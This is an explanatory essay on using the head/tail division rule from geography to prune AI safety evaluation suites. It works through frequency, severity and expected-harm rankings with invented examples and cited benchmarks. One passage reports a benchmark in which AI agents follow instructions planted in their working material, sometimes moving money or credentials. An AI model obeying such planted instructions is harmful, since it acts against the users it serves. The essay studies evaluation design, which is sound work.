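# The head/tail division rule as a way to prune AI safety evaluation suites

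## The head/tail division rule and what it would mean for a safety suite

The head/tail division rule is a method from geography for splitting a list of numbers in two at their average. It suits lists with a few large values and many small ones, such as the populations of cities or the lengths of streets. The values above the average are the head, and those below it are the tail. A cartographer who needs a smaller, simpler map can then draw only the head.

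An AI safety evaluation suite is the set of test cases that developers or outside testers run on an AI system to judge its safety. The cases fall into failure types, which are classes of bad behaviour such as leaking one user's data to another. Suites tend to grow, and evaluators eventually want to shrink them. The head/tail rule is a tempting way to choose what stays because nobody has to pick a threshold by hand. An evaluator averages the numbers on a list, keeps the items above the average, and merges or drops the rest. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a proposal to prune safety suites this way. Whether it's a good idea depends mostly on what the numbers measure, which the rule doesn't specify.

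### Why suites shrink, and what happens to the cases

The most obvious reason to prune is to reduce the work of generating and grading answers. The AIR-Bench 2024 safety suite has 7,723 items, according to the data page *AIR-Bench 2024* from AIMS, a Stanford lab, and is built on a taxonomy of risks from government regulations and company policies. Models don't give the same answer every time, so one answer per item may not be enough. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that many safety evaluations draw only one output per prompt. Others draw hundreds, but even that is probably too few to learn how often a model misbehaves. At 300 answers per item, a suite the size of AIR-Bench needs about 2.3 million answers for each model, and a person or another model has to grade every one.

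Another reason is saturation, which is when most models score so well that a test no longer separates them. AIMS marks AIR-Bench as saturated. Saturation is a weaker reason in a safety suite than in mathematics or coding tests, because a safety test that every current model passes can still reveal a decline in the next model.

Existing methods for shrinking benchmarks mostly aim to preserve overall scores or rankings. The head/tail rule would instead sort failure types into important and unimportant ones. Each important type would stay in the suite as a separate test with its own score, so that somebody notices when it fails. Evaluators could aggregate the unimportant types, merging several into one category with a single score, or drop them.

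Dropping saves the most money but leaves no record if the failure later occurs. Aggregating may save only attention, since all the cases can still run; it saves computation only if evaluators also run fewer cases from the merged category. It also loses information. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) observes that when a benchmark scores only whether a model refused or answered, nobody can tell from the score whether the model was safe, over-cautious, incapable or confused about the instruction. Each of these would call for a different fix.

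How much information a merged score loses also depends on how the scores are combined. *Chain of Risk* (2026), an evaluation of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, grades each output on twenty safety principles, from 1 for no meaningful concern to 5 for a severe violation, and reports both the average and the maximum. Suppose an output scores 1 on nineteen principles and 5 on the twentieth. Its average is 1.2, so close to the best possible score that an evaluator who sees only the average would miss the violation. Its maximum is 5, which reveals a severe violation but not which principle the model broke.

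### The rule and its repeated form

The rule first appeared in *Scaling of Geographic Space from the Perspective of City and Field Blocks* (Jiang and Liu, 2010), which divided the street networks of France, Germany and the United Kingdom into blocks, or areas of land enclosed by roads. Jiang and Liu noticed that the average block size separated small city blocks from large rural ones rather cleanly. They then stated a general rule that the mean of a heavy-tailed variable divides its values into "a high percentage in the tail, and a low percentage in the head."

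A distribution is usually called heavy-tailed if very large values become rare more slowly than they would under an exponential curve. Two standard examples are the power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size x falls as x raised to a negative power, and the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. Jiang and Liu offered the rule only for heavy-tailed data.

A year later, in *Scaling of Geographic Space as a Universal Rule for Map Generalization*, Jiang, Liu and Jia (2011) turned the regularity from a description of data into a rule for selecting what to keep on a map. Mapmakers would keep the objects in the head and "eliminate or aggregate" those in the tail. An evaluator has the same options with a test case, and this is the version of the rule that would carry over to a safety suite.

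Applied over and over, the rule becomes a classification method that Jiang (2012), in *Head/tail Breaks*, named after it. The procedure is short:

1. Compute the mean of all the values.
2. Put the values above the mean in the head and those below it in the tail.
3. If the head is still a small minority, treat it as a new list and go back to the start.
4. Otherwise stop.

Only the head is divided again, because in Jiang's view the values in the tail vary too little to need further division.

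*Living Structure Down to Earth and Up to Heaven* (2019) illustrates the rule with the ten numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10. Their mean is about 0.29, so the head is 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which make up 30 percent of the list and 63 percent of its total. The mean of those three numbers is 0.61. Only the number 1 exceeds it, so the process ends there, with three levels.

Jiang's main example is a list of 5,242 US cities with more than 8,000 people. Jiang credits the 2000 census for the figures, although the data field in the appendix is named POP_1990; the division works the same way in either case. The mean population is 54,353, and 744 cities, or 14 percent, exceed it. Those 744 have a mean of 268,370, which 121 of them exceed. The 121 have a mean of 1,111,291, which 18 exceed. Jiang stopped there, judging that the last 18 no longer had a heavy-tailed distribution, and so ended with four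 classes of city. Multiplying the counts by the means shows that the 744 cities hold about 70 percent of all the people on the list, and that the 121, a little over 2 percent of the cities, hold about 47 percent. For someone drawing a map of where Americans live, it makes sense to leave out the other 4,498 cities, which hold the remaining 30 percent.

Under the stopping condition in the third step, Jiang and colleagues treat a division as invalid if the head makes up more than 40 percent of the list, because it then no longer counts as a minority. They reached this limit when they simplified the coastline of Britain. On the west coast, the rule reduced 1,252 points to 179, then to 38, then to 13. The next head held 6 of those 13 points, or 46 percent, and they declared that level invalid, probably because so few points remained. They gave more than a thousand objects as an example of a large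 enough set. A suite with many thousands of prompts but only a few dozen failure types would fall well short of that if the evaluator wants to divide the types.

The limit has since loosened. Jiang and Yin (2013), in *Ht-Index for Quantifying the Fractal or Scaling Structure of Geographic Features*, allowed a head of 50 percent or more at one level if later levels were under 40 percent. *Living Structure Down to Earth and Up to Heaven* describes a "2.0" version in which the heads need only average 40 percent or less. The choice of version can greatly change the number of levels. Jiang and Yin divided the heights of about 2.9 million points on the US land surface 16 times, with most heads between 37 and 44 percent. The second head was already 44 percent, so under the strict condition the process would have stopped at the second division. Their satellite image of the United States at night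 gave heads of 26, 34 and then 50 percent, and they stopped there. Because the number of levels depends partly on the version of the rule, an evaluator could make a suite larger or smaller by choosing the version. A single division at the mean, which is all that simple pruning needs, avoids this problem.

### Which end is the head?

The terms head and tail will have seemed reversed to readers who know risk analysis, because geographers and risk analysts plot the same data differently. Jiang uses a rank-size plot, which orders cities from largest to smallest. New York is at the far left, and the curve drops steeply, then runs low and flat through thousands of towns. The tall left end is the head and the long flat stretch is the tail. A risk analyst would more likely draw a density curve, with population on the horizontal axis and how common each population is on the vertical axis. On that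 curve, the small towns pile up on the left and New York is far out on the right, in the thin part that statisticians call the tail.

Jiang warned that low-frequency events lie in the head of a rank-size plot but in the tail of a density curve. Other writers use "tail" in the second sense without comment. Newman (2005), in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, writes that in the most unequal power laws essentially all the wealth lies in the tail, meaning that the richest people own it. The "tail risks" in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* are rare harmful outputs. A risk analyst would therefore read "drop the tail" as an instruction to drop the catastrophes, when the rule means dropping small values. To avoid this confusion, it helps to call the region of extreme, improbable values the upper tail and to keep plain "tail" for the many values below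 the mean.

Even when everybody agrees on the terms, it can be unclear what to rank failure types by. A city on Jiang's list has one number, its population. A very large population is unusual among cities, and it is also the reason the city deserves a place on the map. A failure type has at least two numbers that can vary independently, its frequency and its severity, which is how much harm one occurrence does. The head holds the few most severe failure types if an evaluator ranks them by severity, but the few most common if the evaluator ranks them by frequency. Under a frequency ranking, a failure that happens once in ten million conversations falls in the tail, however severe it is.

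This makes it awkward to cite the geographers in support of pruning by frequency. Jiang defended the attention to "low-frequency events because they tend to have high impact", citing as examples news headlines and "black swans", the essayist Nassim Taleb's term for rare events with enormous consequences. By low frequency, Jiang meant that few items on the list have a value that large. An evaluator who ranked events by frequency and kept the head would follow the rule as written but discard the kind of event Jiang wanted to emphasize.

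Ranking failure types by frequency is correct if they all do roughly equal harm, because the common ones then account for most of the harm. Frequency is also easier to get, since evaluators can count failures but have to estimate severity. But a general safety suite covers anything from rudeness to help with weapons, so equal harm is a poor assumption there. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that benchmarks replace simple pass/fail frequencies with calibrated probabilities and express risk as severity times likelihood. Multiplying a failure type's frequency by its severity gives its expected harm, and one could also rank the failure types by expected harm and divide that list at the mean.

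The choice of list also affects how harmful it is to aggregate the tail. Jiang's reason for leaving the tail undivided holds up well for the cities, whose populations differ by a factor of about seven in the tail (8,000 to 54,353 people) and about 135 in the head. But a tail can be uniform in the quantity used to divide the list and vary widely in another. Failure types with similarly low frequencies may have nothing else in common, and a single score for all of them would average trivial failures with grave ones.

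Head/tail breaks can hide structure in the tail, even in the quantity used to make the division. In *Head/Tails breaks*, a guide to a software implementation, Hernangomez (2025) applied the method to an index of conflict in 42 African countries from 1966 to 1978. It singled out Egypt and Sudan at the top and put 27 countries into one bottom class. An older method, which forms classes with little internal variation, spread the same countries more evenly and suggested a cluster of conflicts in western Africa and the Niger basin that head/tail breaks had obscured. Hernangomez concluded that head/tail breaks is good at highlighting outliers but poor at grouping values in the tail.

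The geographers knew that size isn't the same as importance. Jiang and colleagues conceded that a very small city can matter more than a large one, for example as the home town of an important person, and thought that a ranking which included such meanings would make better maps. Jiang and Yin remarked that daily life depends substantially on short, poorly connected streets, which simplified maps leave out for lack of space. This omission is mostly harmless, since a traveller who needs a small street can open a more detailed map. But the user of a pruned safety suite can't check the results of the omitted tests unless somebody keeps running the full suite.

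### How much the mean keeps

Given the shape of a distribution, one can calculate in advance what fraction of the items lies above the mean and what share of the total they hold. For a suite divided by expected harm, the first figure would be the fraction of failure types that keep separate tests, and the second would be the share of all expected harm that those types account for.

Take the power law first. Let m be the smallest possible value and let α, the tail exponent, say how fast large values become rare. The chance that a value exceeds x is

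(m/x)^α.

For α above 1 the mean is mα/(α−1). Putting the mean in place of x gives the fraction of items in the head:

((α−1)/α)^α.

The share of the total held by all items larger than x is (m/x)^(α−1), as follows from the formulas in Newman. Newman's exponent describes the density curve and is therefore larger by 1 than the α used here. Putting in the mean again gives the share held by the head:

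((α−1)/α)^(α−1).

When α is 2, for example, a quarter of the items lie above the mean and hold half of the total. As α falls towards 1, the head gets smaller but holds a larger share of the total.

For a lognormal, let σ be the standard deviation of the logarithms, a measure of how widely the values spread. The mean of a lognormal doesn't sit in the middle of the bell curve of logarithms. The large values pull it up, and it ends up σ/2 standard deviations above the middle. The fraction of items in the head is therefore

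Φ(−σ/2),

where Φ(z) stands for the fraction of an ordinary bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. To find the share of the total, one counts each item in proportion to its size. Weighting by size moves the whole bell curve up by σ standard deviations, so the mean, which hasn't moved, now lies σ/2 below the middle. The share held by the head is

Φ(σ/2).

For a lognormal, these two numbers always add up to 1, so if 10 percent of the items lie above the mean, they hold 90 percent of the total.

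The street blocks make a good test because Jiang and Liu found their sizes to be lognormal and reported the number of blocks and the land area on each side of the mean. Their breakdown by area labels the blocks below the mean as the head, which contradicts the rule as they stated it, so the figures here follow the stated rule. The last two columns show the share of land the head would hold if block sizes followed a lognormal or a power law with the same fraction of blocks above the mean.

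| Country | Blocks above the mean | Share of land they hold | Lognormal predicts | Power law predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 6% | 95% | 94% | 81% |
| Germany | 14% | 88% | 86% | 66% |
| United Kingdom | 10% | 92% | 90% | 72% |

The lognormal comes within about three percentage points each time, and the power law is off by 14 to 22. A lognormal would produce these heads with a σ of about 3.1 for France, 2.2 for Germany and 2.5 for the United Kingdom. The US cities look more like a power law. Newman fitted an α of 1.30 to American cities above 40,000 people, which gives a head of 15 percent of cities with 64 percent of the population. In Jiang's list, the head is 14 percent of cities with 70 percent of the population, which is fairly close given that the list starts at cities of 8,000 people.

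So two lists with heads of nearly the same size can differ a lot in how much of the total the head holds. The UK blocks and an 80/20 power law both put about a tenth of the items above the mean, but that tenth holds 92 percent of the total for the blocks and 73 percent for the power law. An evaluator who knows only that the rule has cut a suite to a tenth of its size doesn't know how much of the harm the removed items covered.

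### The difference from 80/20

The 80/20 principle, or Pareto principle, is the popular observation that about 20 percent of causes produce 80 percent of effects. It is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who found about 1906 that 20 percent of Italians owned 80 percent of the land. Jiang cites it as a relative of the head/tail rule, but the two prune differently. Someone who prunes by 80/20 decides beforehand to keep the top 20 percent, then finds out how much of the total that covers. Under the head/tail rule, the data determine both the size of the head and its share of the total.

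The head/tail rule and the 80/20 rule can divide data differently even when the data follow 80/20 exactly. A power law in which 20 percent of items hold 80 percent of the total has an α of about 1.16, or a density exponent of about 2.16 in the notation of *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024). Only 10 percent of its items exceed the mean, and these hold 73 percent of the total, so the head/tail rule would put half of the "vital" 20 percent in the tail. By contrast, a lognormal with σ of about 1.68 has a head of exactly 20 percent that holds 80 percent of the total.

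| Distribution | Items above the mean | Share of total they hold | Share held by the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1.16 | 10% | 73% | 80% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 19% | 58% | 58% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 25% | 50% | 45% |
| Power law, α = 3 | 30% | 44% | 34% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 31% | 69% | 56% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.68 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 7% | 93% | 98% |
| Exponential | 37% | 74% | 52% |

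Keeping a fixed proportion makes it easier to budget, since a fifth of the suite costs about a fifth of the money. Cutting at the mean might keep 7 percent of the items or 37 percent, and nobody knows which until they have the data. The advantage of using the mean is that the cut adjusts to how concentrated the data are, keeping fewer items when a few of them dominate.

Failure data also don't have to follow an 80/20 split. Hippeläinen (2026), in *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule*, points out that any continuous distribution has some split in which a fraction p yields a fraction 1−p, so only the value of p is of interest. For samples of 100 to 100,000 observations, Hippeläinen calculated a p of 0.15 to 0.26 for exponential data and 0.20 to 0.29 for normally distributed data, neither of which has a heavy tail. Six real datasets that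 plausibly follow power laws gave more lopsided splits, with p from 0.024 to 0.147. Hippeläinen divides the range of values rather than the list of items, so these figures aren't comparable with the table above. Even so, a split near 80/20 is weak evidence that the data have any special structure, and a poor reason in itself for deciding that the remaining 80 percent of a suite is trivial.

### What the 40 percent condition fails to show

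The 40 percent condition is only a partial safeguard against applying the rule to unsuitable data. The rule is for heavy-tailed data, which have small heads, so a head above 40 percent is a sign to stop, but a smaller head doesn't show that the data are heavy-tailed.

The exponential distribution is the clearest counterexample, since a heavy tail is usually defined as one heavier than an exponential's. The chance that an exponential value exceeds the mean is 1/e, or 37 percent, which is under the limit. The distribution also passes at every later division, because the part of an exponential curve above any threshold has the same shape as the whole. Each new head is about 37 percent of the one before, until the sample runs out. In Hernangomez's tests on samples of five million values, exponential data produced 16 classes, one more than a power law with an α of 14, while bell-curve data produced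 2. A log-Cauchy distribution, whose upper tail is far heavier than any power law's, produced only 6. Passing many times therefore doesn't show that a tail is especially heavy either.

Jiang acknowledged this and "loosely" counted the exponential as heavy-tailed, partly because it can be extremely hard to tell from a power law or a lognormal in real datasets. The distinction matters little for maps. It matters in a safety suite because the worst failure on record is a fair guide to the worst still to come if the distribution is exponential, but not if it is truly heavy-tailed. Counting the values above the mean can't replace formal statistical tests for heavy tails.

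The condition is even easier to meet with a coarse scoring scale. Suppose a suite has 100 failure types, 70 with a severity of 1 and 30 with a severity of 5, the ends of a five-point scale like the one in *Chain of Risk*. The mean is 2.2, the head is 30 percent, and the condition holds. But the distribution has no heavy tail, since no value can exceed 5. The largest city on Jiang's list, by contrast, is 915 times the size of the smallest. If real harms differ by factors of thousands or millions, a five-point scale removes the large differences that the rule was supposed to exploit, because the worst possible failure counts only five times as much as the mildest.

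### When the mean won't hold still

In a power law with α of 1 or less, the theoretical mean is infinite because the contributions of rare, enormous values add up without limit. Any actual list still has a finite average, so the head/tail rule will still divide it into a head and a tail. But Newman explains that this average can vary enormously from one sample to another, so it is no guide to what the next sample will give.

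The average also rises as data accumulate. The largest of n values grows roughly as n^(1/α), and when α is below 1 the few largest values make up most of the sum, so the average grows roughly as n^(1/α − 1). With α at 0.7, going from a thousand observations to a million raises the typical average about 19 times and cuts the fraction of items above it to about an eighth of what it was. An item that was well inside the head of the small sample may therefore be in the tail of the large one, even though the item itself hasn't changed.

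Exponents this low occur in records of real losses. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collected estimates of about 0.7 for some windstorm losses, about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, and between 0.6 and 1.5 for earthquake losses. No real loss can have an infinite mean, because the world's money is finite, so one could cap the losses in these models. Chen and Wang reply that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that capping them can give varying or misleading results.

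A milder form of the same problem occurs when the mean is finite. Hernangomez drew 1,000 values from an 80/20 power law with a true mean of about 7.2. The sample's mean was 5.7, and 14.5 percent of the values lay above it instead of the theoretical 10 percent. Samples usually err in this direction because most of them miss the very rare values that raise the true mean. A suite built from the failures seen so far would probably have too low an average severity, and therefore too many failures in its head, until somebody discovered a really bad one.

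In the earlier example, the head of the ten numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10 held three values. Adding an eleventh number, 10, raises the mean from 0.29 to about 1.18, which leaves only the 10 in the head. If the numbers were severities, finding one extreme failure would remove the three worst failures already known from the list of separate tests, even though each is as harmful as before.

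Where an infinite mean can't be ruled out, Chen and Wang advise using methods based on the order of the values rather than on averages. For a suite, that would mean keeping a fixed number or fraction of the failure types, starting with the most severe. A new extreme case would then barely change the cut, since it would displace at most one other test, but the evaluator would again have to choose the threshold by hand.

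## A worked suite of 1,000 failure types, divided by frequency, severity and expected harm

Suppose a suite tests for 1,000 failure types, numbered from most to least common, and the frequency of type r is proportional to 1/r. Type 2 then occurs half as often as type 1, and type 1,000 occurs a thousandth as often. This example is invented, but its numbers are simple enough that readers can check the results of applying the head/tail rule.

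If the type ranked r has a relative frequency of 1/r, the 1,000 frequencies add up to about 7.485, and their mean is about 0.0075. The first 133 types are above the mean, so they form the head, and they account for 73 percent of all failures. An 80/20 cut would keep 200 types and cover about 79 percent, so its 67 extra types add less than 6 percentage points. Dividing the head again leaves 24 types with about 50 percent of all failures, and a third division leaves 6 types with 33 percent. Each head contains well under 40 percent of the types being divided, which is the rule's limit.

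Real software failures are at least this concentrated. Windows Error Reporting, Microsoft's system for collecting crash reports, sorts them into "buckets" that should each correspond to one bug. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) found that the largest buckets, well under 1 percent of the total, held a quarter of all reports, while the smallest 88 to 93 percent of buckets held another quarter. In the invented suite, the three most common types make up about a quarter of failures, and the least common 85 percent or so make up another quarter. Raymond Chen, in *Work Harder, Not Smarter*, a column about Windows programming, reports that 20 percent of bugs cause 80 percent of failures and that 1 percent cause 50 percent. In the invented suite, the corresponding figures are 79 and 39 percent. Crashes differ from harmful behaviour by an AI system, but they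 show that a 1/r pattern is plausible.

### The case for dividing by frequency

If failures of all 1,000 types are equally harmful, the 133 types in the head account for 73 percent of both the failures and the expected harm. An evaluator who tests only the head keeps 13 percent of the tests but no longer covers 27 percent of the expected harm.

Counting failures takes little effort, and it also protects against lobbying. Glerum and colleagues wanted programmers to fix the bugs that affected the most users, "not just the bugs hit by the loudest customers." A safety team faces a similar problem if every group in the company thinks its own tests should be kept.

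Chen describes a programmer who had to halve the crashes and hangs in one component. Five kinds of failure made up more than 60 percent of the reports, and all five had the same cause. One fix cut the failure rate by a factor of 2.5. Hippeläinen accepts that focusing on the "vital few" can be useful when resources are limited and the distribution is highly skewed, but warns that the consequences depend on the actual distribution.

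However, Microsoft used frequency to decide which bugs to fix first, and kept counting the rest. Microsoft's *How many failure reports does a bug have to get* (2010) compares each report to a vote, and a bug with few votes stays on the chart. Once programmers fix the most common bugs, the others move up, and the distribution flattens. The 500 largest buckets held 65 percent of the reports for Windows Vista but 58 percent for its first service pack. Evaluators who drop a failure type from a suite stop collecting reports of it, so it can't move up the ranking later.

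Chen's story also shows how much the list depends on the way people divide failures into types. Reports that seemed to describe five problems all described one. In the invented suite, type 100 has a frequency of 0.01 and is in the head. If an evaluator splits it into two equally common subtypes, each has a frequency of 0.005, and both fall into the tail although the system's behaviour hasn't changed. A team that splits grave failures into many types and lumps trivial ones together would therefore push the grave ones towards the tail.

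### When rarer failures do more harm

The same 133 types account for less of the expected harm if rarer failures are more severe. If severity grows as the square root of r, type 100 is 10 times as harmful as type 1, and type 1,000 is about 32 times as harmful. The 133 types still account for 73 percent of failures but only 35 percent of expected harm. If severity grows in proportion to r, they account for 13 percent of expected harm, equal to their share of the types. If it grows as the square of r, they account for less than 2 percent.

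A moderate difference in severity is enough to undermine the frequency ranking. If severity grows as a power of r, half of the expected harm lies outside the head once the rarest type is about 7.5 times as harmful as the most common one.

One can also work out when the rare types win in general. Let the frequency of type r be proportional to

r^(−a)

and its severity to

r^b.

A larger a means that failures are more concentrated in the common types, and a larger b means that severity rises faster with rarity. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm of type r, which is proportional to

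r^(b−a).

What matters is how the sum of these terms behaves as the number of types, N, grows. If b − a is greater than −1, the sum grows roughly as N^(b−a+1) and has no limit. Any fixed number of common types, whether 133 or 10,000, then holds a smaller and smaller share of it. If b − a is less than −1, the sum approaches a limit, and a fixed number of common types can hold nearly all the expected harm however many rare types somebody adds. So the rare types dominate as their number grows when

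b > a − 1,

and the break-even point is b = a − 1.

At break-even, expected harm is proportional to 1/r, and every tenfold stretch of the list contributes a similar amount. The invented suite with equal severities is exactly at break-even, because it has a = 1 and b = 0. Its types 1 to 10 contribute 2.9 units of expected harm, while types 11 to 100 and types 101 to 1,000 contribute 2.3 units each. Any steady rise of severity with rarity will eventually shift the balance of expected harm towards the rare types.

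If failures are more concentrated, with a equal to 2, the rare types dominate only if severity grows faster than r. If frequencies are flatter, with a below 1, the rare types dominate a long list even if all types are equally severe. Fixing the most common failures flattens the distribution, as happened with Windows Vista, which lowers the break-even point. Pruning by frequency may therefore be acceptable for one version of a system but not the next, even if no failure has become more severe.

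"Eventually" can mean a very long suite, though. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the head of a 1,000-type suite still holds 65 percent of expected harm. A head divided from the tail at the mean also gets bigger as the suite grows, so its share falls more slowly than that of a fixed number of types, and levels off if a is below 1. The condition shows which way the balance moves as a suite gets longer, but for a suite of a given size it's better to add up the expected harm in the head and the tail.

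Whether severity rises with rarity has to be tested, and the answer probably varies between systems. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) presents a benchmark that plants unwanted requests in the material an AI agent works with. When the requests tested whose instructions an agent would follow, agents complied in 46 percent of runs if the action was reversible and 45 percent if it moved money or credentials. For another kind of planted request, called an injection, the figures were 16 and 12 percent. These rates measure how often agents comply with a planted request, not how often they would meet one in ordinary use. But they suggest that evaluators can't assume rarer failures are more severe.

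Even if severity were unrelated to frequency, the most severe of the 1,000 types would have an 87 percent chance of being outside the head, because 87 percent of the types are.

### One catastrophic type

If type 900 has a severity of 1,000,000 and every other type has a severity of 1, the expected harm of type 900 is 1,000,000/900, or about 1,111, while the other 999 types together have an expected harm of about 7.5. Type 900 therefore accounts for more than 99 percent of the total expected harm, though it accounts for only about one failure in 6,700.

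Dividing the suite by frequency removes type 900. The head holds 73 percent of failures but only half a percent of expected harm. If the evaluator merges the tail instead of dropping it, type 900 accounts for about one in 1,800 failures in the merged category, too few to visibly affect that category's score. A developer could then eliminate every failure in the head and report a 73 percent drop in failures, while reducing expected harm by only half a percent.

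A blog post, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, makes a similar argument about a fire insurer. After each big fire, the insurer finds a way to prevent that sort of fire, until it has eliminated 95 percent of fires. Its expected loss doesn't fall, because the post assumes that the rarest fires are so destructive that the expected loss is infinite. Readers objected that an insurer's liability is capped. The blogger replied that most real long-tail problems come from large numbers of unrelated rare events, each with bounded consequences. The invented suite covers both cases with finite losses. Type 900 is a single enormous harm, and the version in which severity grows as the square root of r has many rare types that are each moderately harmful.

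Type 900 had a real counterpart in 2008. John Lambert, a Microsoft security specialist interviewed on the podcast Darknet Diaries, was searching for signs of unknown attacks at a time when the company received more than a billion crash reports a month. One report, from a Windows component that had already produced many millions, led Lambert and a colleague to a flaw that let attackers take over any Windows computer remotely. Microsoft issued an emergency patch, and about 400 million machines had it within a week. The Conficker worm later used the flaw, among other methods, to infect some ten million computers.

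In a ranking by volume, a flaw with a single report would have ranked at the bottom. If Microsoft had merged all reports from that component into one category, that report would have been lost among millions about an older flaw. The podcast chose this case for its dramatic outcome and doesn't include how many other single reports led to no useful finding. But Lambert could find the report only because Microsoft had kept it.

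Dividing the invented suite by severity has the opposite effect. The mean severity is about 1,001, so type 900 is the only type in the head. The evaluator would keep it and merge the other 999. Those 999 types account for less than 1 percent of expected harm, even though one of them, type 1, causes 13 percent of all failures. Dividing by expected harm gives the same result, because type 900 raises the mean to 1.12 and even type 1 has an expected harm of 1.

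The two methods disagree if the catastrophe is less extreme. If type 900 has a severity of 1,000, dividing by severity still leaves it alone in the head, but it accounts for only 13 percent of expected harm. Dividing by expected harm puts it in the head with the 116 most common types, and these 117 types account for 75 percent.

The table shows how many types each division keeps and what share of all expected harm they hold.

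| Severity of the types | Divided by frequency | Divided by severity | Divided by expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 133 types, 73% | None above the mean | 133 types, 73% |
| Grows as the square root of r | 133 types, 35% | 555 types, 34% | 261 types, 50% |
| Grows as r | 133 types, 13% | 500 types, 50% | None above the mean |
| Type 900 at 1,000, others at 1 | 133 types, 64% | 1 type, 13% | 117 types, 75% |
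| Type 900 at 1,000,000, others at 1 | 133 types, 0.5% | 1 type, 99% | 1 type, 99% |

The frequency division keeps the same 133 types in every row because it doesn't depend on severity. For any given number of tests, ranking by expected harm captures the most expected harm, as long as the estimates are right. Dividing by severity is useful for finding a single catastrophic type but works poorly when severity rises gradually. In the second and third rows, the head by severity has 555 and 500 types, more than the 40 percent condition allows.

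Jiang noticed that the choice of variable matters for maps as well. A street network is heavy-tailed if one counts the connections of each whole street, but not if one counts the connections at each junction. Jiang concluded that one has to choose the correct perspective to see the pattern. For a map, that means choosing the variable that shows the structure. An evaluator can't choose by that standard, because the frequencies in the third row have a clear head and tail but don't show where the harm is.

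In that row, frequency falls exactly as fast as severity rises, so every type has the same expected harm. No type is above the mean, so the rule can't divide them. Any 133 types would hold 13 percent of the expected harm, so an evaluator who had to save money might as well choose them at random. In practice the estimates would vary a little, and around half of the types would probably be above the mean by chance. Under the 40 percent condition, the evaluator would then correctly stop dividing.

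*A Recursive Definition of Goodness of Space* (2019), which uses head/tail breaks to judge the quality of places, gives an example of data that fail the condition. The numbers from 1 to 10 have a mean of 5.5, with five numbers on each side, so the method doesn't apply. But an evaluator who divided the third-row suite by frequency would get no such warning, because the head would be only 13 percent of the types and the condition would hold.

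### Severities that nobody has measured

The obvious objection to using severity is that it has to be guessed for catastrophes that haven't happened. The severity of 1,000,000 for type 900 could as easily be 10,000 or 100 million. Expected harm is frequency multiplied by severity, so it is also a guess, even if the frequency was carefully counted.

The severity scales now used in AI evaluations don't solve this problem. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) evaluates AI medical advice to patients and scores its severity from 0 to 5. In the category for treatment instructions, "stop your insulin" is a 5 and a suggestion to try a saline rinse is a 1. When an answer has several faults, the evaluation uses the highest score instead of adding them up, because severity is "ordinal, not additive," meaning that the scores rank harms but don't measure the distance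 between them. The same reasoning rules out multiplying the scores by frequency, since a 5 doesn't represent five times as much harm as a 1.

Another medical benchmark, *First, do NOHARM* (2025), does assign numerical weights to mild, moderate and severe harms, in the ratio 1:8:24. Its multipliers come from trying many combinations and looking for stable rankings. That's a sensible way to compare models, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

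*MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, uses GPT-4o to score severity from 0 to 10, where scores from 7 to 10 mean lethal or catastrophic harm. Treating these scores as quantities would make the worst catastrophe count less than 1.5 times as much as the mildest lethal harm.

These limits can decide whether a test is kept, though whoever chose the scale probably wasn't thinking about pruning. On a scale from 1 to 5, type 900 would score 5 and have an expected harm of 5/900, or 0.0056. The mean is 0.0075, so even a division by expected harm would put this catastrophe in the tail. If all the other types score 1, no type beyond number 667 can reach the head on a five-point scale, however severe it is. On a ten-point scale, type 900 would be in the head, with an expected harm of 10/900, or 0.011.

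A scale without an upper limit is more forgiving. The next table shows the results of dividing by expected harm for different guesses at the severity of type 900, with every other type's severity set to 1.

| Guessed severity of type 900 | Is type 900 kept? | Other types kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 133 |
| 10 | Yes | 133 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 116 |
| 10,000 | Yes | 53 |
| 100,000 | Yes | 8 |
| 1,000,000 | Yes | 0 |

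Any guess of 7 or more keeps type 900. If the true figure is 1,000,000, the evaluator could underestimate it by a factor of 100,000 and still keep the test. The guess affects the ordinary types much more, since anywhere from 0 to 133 of them stay depending on a number nobody can verify.

Unknown frequency is a worse problem. An evaluator who has never seen type 900 might record its frequency as zero, which would make its expected harm zero however severe it is. The first 1,000 failures from the invented suite have an 86 percent chance of including none of type 900. Dividing by expected harm therefore keeps the catastrophe only if somebody has a reasonable estimate of both its frequency and its severity.

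Coarser versions of expected harm have a similar difficulty with rare catastrophes. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades a model's answers on a four-level scale that combines the severity and likelihood of harm. Harm is negligible if the worst case is mild or the likelihood is extremely low, and high if the worst case is severe or serious harm is likely. An answer with a severe but extremely unlikely worst case meets both definitions, so the grader, also an AI model, has to choose between the lowest level and the highest.

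### Exempting a class instead of guessing a number

A good reply to the objection about guesswork is that an evaluator may not need a number. The evaluator can exempt type 900 from pruning knowing only that it belongs among the worst failures. People can often agree on that even if their estimates of the damage differ by a factor of a thousand.

Some systems for monitoring AI agents already use rough classes this way. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts four severity classes from MIL-STD-882E, a US military safety standard, and uses them to decide which failures a human sees, regardless of how often those failures occur. Catastrophic and critical failures always go to a human, reviewers sample the marginal ones, and software handles or defers the negligible ones.

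*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses an AI judge to score the severity of each error from 0 to 10, then groups the scores into low, medium and high before computing results. These classes are easier to defend than the scores, though they still depend on the AI's judgment.

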